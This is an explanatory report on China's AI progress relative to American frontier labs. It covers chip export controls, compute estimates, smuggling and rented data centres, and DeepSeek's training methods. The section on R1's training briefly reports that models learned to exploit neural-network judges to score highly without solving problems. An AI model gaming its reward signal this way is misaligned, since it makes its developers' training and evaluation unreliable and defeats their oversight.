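# China's AI Progress, the Lead of Western Frontier Labs, and the Consequences for Security

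## The question, the companies and the terms

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are in the United States or China. These models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer for a user. American companies have led, but their lead over Chinese companies has shrunk at some times and grown at others since October 2022, when the US government first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

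The size of that distance matters for cyberattack and cyberdefence and for the balance between the two countries' armed forces. It also matters for a recurring argument against regulating or slowing AI development in the United States, which is that an authoritarian rival would then take over the frontier. The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that builds models at or near it. Many of those who estimate the distance have an interest in the answer. American labs compete with the Chinese firms they describe, American agencies ask Congress for money to hold those firms back, and Chinese state media have reasons to report success.

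### Four meanings of leadership

A country can lead in AI by having the most capable model, the largest market for its models, the widest use of AI across its economy, or the greatest military advantage from AI. American officials often speak as if these came together. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the thinking behind it as a belief in a contest with a single finish line, whose winner gets the economic, military and geopolitical rewards at once. Two months earlier, David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had used the same phrase in a narrower sense, in which winning means supplying the world. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, he cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

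The two governments are also backing different kinds of leadership. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, says Washington is betting that the best models will bring a permanent strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting that cheap models, widely used and built into factories and machines, will matter more in the end. The bank points to the Industrial Revolution, when the spread of new tools mattered at least as much as their invention. It still believes the United States has a meaningful overall lead, though a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume.

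Who has the larger market depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while American companies earned far more from selling access to theirs. Military advantage is even less closely tied to test scores, because an armed force has to obtain a model, adapt it, and trust it enough to build it into planning, intelligence work or weapons. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) complains that the word "race" obscures these differences. Arguments about security nonetheless tend to start from the most capable model, on the assumption that capability can be turned into the other kinds of leadership.

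### The companies

Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models but do not usually lead. The most important Chinese companies come from a much larger field.

| Company | Country | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | AI company founded by former OpenAI staff |
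| OpenAI | US | GPT | AI company, maker of ChatGPT |
| Google | US | Gemini | Search and advertising company |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Side project of a quantitative hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | AI startup |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | Spun out of Tsinghua University |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online retail and cloud company |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance | Owner of TikTok |
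| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M series | AI startup |

"Western" in this context means mostly American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France, Britain and Canada. The count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. It measures output rather than quality, and Alibaba, for example, has eleven entries to Anthropic's seven. But it does show how few notable models come from outside the United States and China. A few years ago Britain and France could still hope to compete at the frontier, but American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that only the United States and China can now do so, because of the scale of talent, energy and computing power required.

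China's AI industry is structured differently from the West's, with dozens of companies maintaining their own model families, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi. New models also come from unexpected companies. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month, Gul reports, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Usage there reflects price as well as ability, so the ranking does not show that Meituan is at the frontier. China has so many AI developers partly because provincial and city officials advance by showing results in sectors that Beijing has marked as strategic, so they compete to attract AI firms. American Affairs describes vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of a company's bill for renting computing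 power, with Hangzhou offering up to $1.1 million in a single voucher.

Gul considers this dispersal a strength, because one or two companies can fail without taking China out of the contest and foreign observers do not know where to look for the next surprise. But it also divides money among more companies. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, by Chan's figures. China's companies may produce many good models without any of them being able to afford the largest training run.

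### How a model is made and where compute enters

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. Most of the dispute over chips is about compute.

A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network processes an enormous body of text and other material, typically trying to predict what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge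 but has not yet been trained to be useful.

Developers then refine the model. The most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones, making similar answers more likely. Sometimes people judge which answers are good. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them, so developers can train models on long problems with little human labour. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to adjust the weights and to generate attempts, since the model must try a problem, often many times, before there is anything to reward.

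Inference is the use of the finished model. Answering each question takes compute, and a "reasoning" model uses more because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Up to about 2024, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a growing share has since come from refinement after pretraining and from letting models work for longer at the time of use. JPMorganChase notes that serving millions of customers over a model's lifetime can take more compute than building the model did. A lab that is short of chips must therefore pretrain on a smaller scale, run fewer experiments, and either turn customers away or give them a model that does less reasoning.

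Developers can avoid part of this cost through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can help other developers follow sooner.

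### Open weights, benchmarks and lag

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most leading Chinese developers have released models in this form. The American frontier labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Developers that release their weights give up both abilities, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

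A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to score models, such as answering graduate-level science questions or fixing real software bugs. Benchmarks let evaluators compare models, but the scores can mislead. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory, so some evaluators use held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep from developers. Many benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings.

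Lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, estimated the lag for GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in an interview for Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Chinese labs had models that matched it on various benchmarks about one and a half to two years later.

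The lag can be measured exactly only after the follower has reached the leader's earlier level. If the leader passed a level ten months ago and nobody has matched it, one can say only that the lag is at least ten months, and it may already be changing. The measured lag also depends on which benchmark sets the level. Outsiders usually have to work from release dates, although labs may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

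### China's plan and Washington's confidence

In July 2017, well before ChatGPT, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. In it, the State Council acknowledged that China was behind developed countries and lacked, among other things, original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

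Much of the document concerns applying AI in manufacturing, medicine, agriculture, courts and city management. It also calls for military and civilian researchers to adapt each other's results for their own use. A later policy, AI Plus, goes further on the economic side. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the text of that policy, calls for the use of AI in six fields, from science and industry to public administration, and for new "smart terminals" and AI agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also promises support for open-source AI. The penetration targets are less demanding than they sound, because smart terminals include cars, phones and home appliances, and a country could meet the targets with models well behind the frontier.

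Observers disagree about what these plans imply. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output across many sectors, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or outperform people at almost any intellectual task. But the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have both named AGI as their mission, and an essay in American Affairs interprets Beijing as indulging several approaches without having settled on one. The second reading seems safer, because published plans are good evidence of what a government wants its officials to do but weaker evidence of what it would do if one of its companies came close to AGI.

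Until late 2024, the common belief in Washington was that China was years behind. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and vowed to keep that lead. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reported that she made the remarks in a speech asking Congress for more money to enforce export controls.

The fullest case for the belief had appeared that June, when Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. Among the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, Ernie Bot, made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation. They compared Chinese labs to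 a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Unlike Raimondo, they meant to reassure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China pull ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that the lead was long enough for the United States to regulate safely.

Estimates of the American lead were unstable, as those of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, show. In November 2017 he expected the United States to stay ahead for five years and China then to catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). In May 2024 he put the lead at two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", as Analytics India Magazine reported. By November 2024, speaking at Harvard, he said the United States was falling behind.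 He credited Chinese subsidies and electricity supply, and said the chip controls had "worked for a while", as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. Such a large change within six months reflects how weakly the estimates were tied to evidence more than anything Chinese labs did in that time. Two months later DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the gap turned out to be "far narrower" than many had anticipated, in the words of JPMorganChase.

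## October 2022 to 2026: chip export controls and the difference in computing power

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Weaker chips remained legal, and BIS used two measurements to distinguish them from the restricted ones. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its bandwidth was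 at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, met both thresholds.

Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either number, and it lowered the bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the resulting A800 as roughly equal in arithmetic performance to the A100, and the H800 to the newer H100. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023. The revision dropped the bandwidth test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance relative to the chip's area, which covered some weaker chips.

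Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of the H200, an improved H100, but it had unusually fast memory. Training depends mostly on arithmetic. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer users, involves spending much of the time fetching weights from memory. The H20 was well suited to this, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. The 2023 thresholds therefore held back training much more than inference, at a time when developers were starting to rely more on inference.

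### Lithography and memory

The United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, because restrictions on chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones. Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, a process called lithography, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep these machines from China and that the Biden administration later restricted a much wider range of equipment. Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils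 more chips. Chhabra testified that China was struggling to produce 7-nanometre chips in volume. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, was already mass-producing that generation in 2018.

The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of each other and mounted next to the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, says Chinese companies cannot make it at scale. A Chinese chipmaker may therefore have more processors than it has memory for. Even companies that face no restrictions find HBM hard to buy, because the AI boom has made it scarce worldwide.

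### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration tightened the rules, loosened them, and then tightened them again. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that BIS also stopped H20 sales to China in April but allowed them again three months later. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, and according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), sales did not resume.

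The administration made a larger concession in December 2025, when Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the US government 25 percent of the proceeds. Days earlier, Chhabra had urged senators to resist sales of this class of chip. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule allowing it to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Members of Congress were meanwhile becoming interested in restricting remote access to chips, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticised the "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish.

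An H200 has more than six times the arithmetic performance of an H20, so large sales could have changed the balance considerably, but few of the chips reached China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. That is probably too low, because six days later Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in a single quarter, enough to buy roughly twice as many chips. Those sales were still only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. Nvidia also said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

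Meanwhile, Chinese companies were getting far more compute by renting it. The rules governed where chips went and who owned them, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally use one over the internet if another company owned it and kept it in, for example, Malaysia. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to this practice, and in August 2026 a US agency began to map it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

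A US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, counted across all sites that operate as one. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A frontier training run uses far more than that, so the rule also covers a good deal of ordinary commercial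 use.

BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption could matter to ByteDance, which rents a great deal of compute abroad, since recommending TikTok videos and training language models can require the same chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get TSMC to manufacture their products, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

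The Commerce Department seems to have been unwilling to issue the 2026 rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of standing in the way for months.

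In December 2026, Chinese companies still cannot buy EUV machines or Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. BIS considers licences for H200-class chips case by case, but Nvidia is not shipping any. Renting chips abroad on a large scale requires a licence, though this rule could still change because BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Congress may also go further. On 4 December, *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), listed the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, as bills still to come.

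### How much compute each side has

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much compute China has. The most detailed public estimate, from ChinaTalk, counts chips through roughly the end of 2025, grouped by how Chinese companies obtained them. Because the chips differ so much in speed, the estimate converts them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as half an H100.

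| How Chinese companies got the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Renting in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

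The figures for purchases and Chinese production come mostly from company reports and shipment data. For smuggling and renting, ChinaTalk assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the size of a particular data centre, and calculated the total for 200,000 random draws from those ranges. As a check, a second analyst estimated how much compute China would need for the models it trains and serves, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement provides only limited support because the second method relied heavily on guesswork, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

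The conversion measures only arithmetic, so it undervalues the H20, whose strength is its memory. It also assumes that Chinese chips perform as advertised.

Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which China would have about 14 percent. Most of the rest is American. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

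*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's total implies a smaller advantage. If China can use 2.8 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, the rest of the world has about six times as much. Without the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the ratio is about ten to one. Chinese labs can train on those rented chips, though the November rule may end their access. The American advantage may also have grown since ChinaTalk's count, because Parrack was writing in October 2026, after a year in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than doubled. Nine to one is a reasonable figure for the two countries' own chips, but it probably overstates the difference in what their companies can use.

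The difference is smaller between individual companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That ratio is more relevant for comparing the labs' models than the national one, which also includes the chips that run cloud services, search engines and advertising.

### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei, the telecommunications company, accounts for more than three quarters of China's domestic AI compute. Since early 2024 Chinese customers have acquired about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. At least nine other companies make AI chips. Alibaba's chip division has sold about 470,000, but their combined computing power equals that of only about 70,000 H100s.

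Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent in 2026. That estimate compares Huawei with all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the two figures are not far apart. The projected fall from 4 to 2 percent reflects faster expected growth at Nvidia, not fewer or worse chips from Huawei.

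American chips are more capable than Chinese ones, and more of them are made. In December 2025 Chhabra estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that probably a hundred times as many were produced. The Hudson Institute puts the performance gap at five to eight times and says it could reach 17 times by 2027. It also says that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is weaker than the H100, which dates from 2022. Both Chhabra and the Hudson Institute use these numbers to argue for export controls, but the numbers are broadly consistent with ChinaTalk's count, in which a 910C is worth about three quarters of an H100.

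The best evidence on Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, a model that Meituan trained entirely on them. It shows that they can handle training at a scale where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and the software has to cope when some fail. It is much weaker evidence about supply, since one company can gather enough chips for one model while the country as a whole is short of them. Other Chinese developers still go to considerable trouble to use Nvidia chips. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

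### Smuggling and rented data centres

Smugglers usually have a company outside China order servers from a normal supplier and then pass them on through brokers. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales in China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, it gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each was thought to handle, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

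A single case can change such estimates. ChinaTalk's modeled estimate for 2025 was originally 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised it to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others in March 2026 with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China and allege that most of the rest were also headed there.

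Trade statistics point in the same direction. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues find a much larger mismatch for Taiwan, where most of these servers originate: by value, China reports 75 times as many arriving as Taiwan reports sending. Some of the mismatch is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value these suspicious shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026, and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts of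 power have ended up in China. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that the Supermicro servers would have needed just over 100 megawatts. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from private data that Nanos and colleagues sell to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and such rentals were generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China.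 He resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and was reinstated within the month. On 3 December, a Senate committee questioned him about smuggling.

Renting is the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate and the most uncertain. Much of it takes place in Southeast Asia, above all in a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems unconvincing, since chips in a training run exchange data mainly with others in the same building, and the distance to Beijing therefore matters little. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that both companies already train models on chips abroad.

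Smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute in Grunewald's estimate and slightly more than half in ChinaTalk's. If the November rule ended all renting, China would lose about a third of its compute. There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

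### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

In its paper *2028*, Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have talent, data and cheap electricity, and that the export controls hold them back by limiting their compute. Anthropic competes with those labs and would benefit if they had fewer chips, but some of its evidence comes from China. Executives at leading Chinese labs have named compute as their main constraint and blamed the export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight, because a company that wanted Washington to drop the controls would do better to call them useless.

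It is harder to say how much of the nine-to-one ratio comes from the controls. Part of it comes from differences in spending. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News, far more than even Alibaba plans to invest. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, but probably not enough to match the Americans. Chhabra rightly asked senators to consider where the United States would be without the controls, but estimates of compute can't show this.

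The opposing argument is that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), written for investors, argues that Washington may be helping Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, in a way that subsidies never could. Before his resignation, Huang similarly argued to Trump that American companies selling abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Nvidia would have profited from those sales, but the mechanism is plausible. A customer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei instead and work around the faults in its chips and software. Huawei can then use the revenue and experience to improve its next generation of products.

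The evidence so far gives this argument only limited support. Beijing was already spending heavily on chips under the Made in China 2025 plan, years before October 2022, which means much of the drive for self-sufficiency did not come from the controls. Its decision to restrict the H20 after Washington had allowed it again is stronger evidence. If the Chinese government will turn away American chips to protect its own industry, lifting the controls would not necessarily slow that industry down. Chinese production also remains tiny compared with American production after four years of controls.

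The two arguments also concern different periods. Controls can reduce the compute that Chinese labs have in 2026 and still leave Huawei stronger in 2030. Whether Huawei does become stronger depends largely on the supply of chipmaking tools and memory, because extra demand for its chips helps it little while its suppliers cannot make more of them. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT mass-produces HBM in 2027 and 2028, the demand that the controls have pushed towards Huawei will become much more valuable to Huawei.

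Some observers think scarcity has also forced Chinese labs to find ways of training good models with less compute. Anthropic replies that labs discover such methods by running experiments, which takes compute too, so the side with more chips should find more methods.

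## January 2025 to September 2026: how Chinese labs came close with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that did more with less compute. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose open-weight model trained on only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time, although it was weaker on factual questions in English and slightly worse than Claude at software engineering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and published its weights and training method. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier and had not published how it was trained.

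The training cost alarmed investors more than the scores did. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, while *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough figure of $100 million for GPT-4o. Nvidia's share price rested on the expectation that better models would need ever more chips. On 27 January 2025 the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Many people called the release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Investors were wrong to fear for Nvidia's sales. American companies went on buying more chips, since a method that makes training cheaper also lets a lab with plenty of chips train a better model. But R1 showed that a Chinese lab could follow OpenAI within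 months.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary network uses all its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because DeepSeek built it as a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain a router and 256 small networks called experts. The router scores how well each expert suits the token, and the eight with the highest scores process it, together with one shared expert that processes every token. V3 therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that an ordinary network of the same size would need.

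This design still requires all 671 billion parameters to sit in memory, spread over many chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another. That traffic was a particular problem on the H800, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the American rules of 2022. DeepSeek wrote software that moves data for one batch of text while the chips are calculating another, which avoided most of the delay. It also had to stop the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts while others sat idle. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the routing scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

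DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention requires. Attention is how a model compares each token with earlier ones to determine which of them matter. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these lists take up so much memory that they limit how many users a chip can serve. V3 stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the reduction in memory at up to 93.3 percent. Chinese labs have also reduced the number of comparisons. Their algorithms cut the complexity of the calculation by about a factor of ten, according to Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

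Another saving came from using shorter numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit ones, which take half the memory and which an H800 can multiply about twice as fast. Shorter numbers mean more rounding, and the errors can build up over trillions of tokens and ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. It says that nobody had shown the technique to work on such a large model before, and that it never had to restart training from an earlier point.

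R1 reduced the need for people to write examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any such examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked each answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or running the code on test cases, and rewarded correct answers. It also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models in large training runs tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

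The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is then 0.25, each correct answer scores about +1.7, and each wrong answer about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The usual alternative to GRPO trains a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves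 the computing resources the second network would need.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore started the final R1's training with several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added further stages.

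R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or more than five million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A lab with few chips can do this only if its model needs little compute to generate text, so V3's efficiency also made R1 feasible. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, however. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek had to go back to using neural networks as judges, and it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because the model otherwise learned to exploit them.

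### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Refinement after pretraining | 5,000 | $10,000 |
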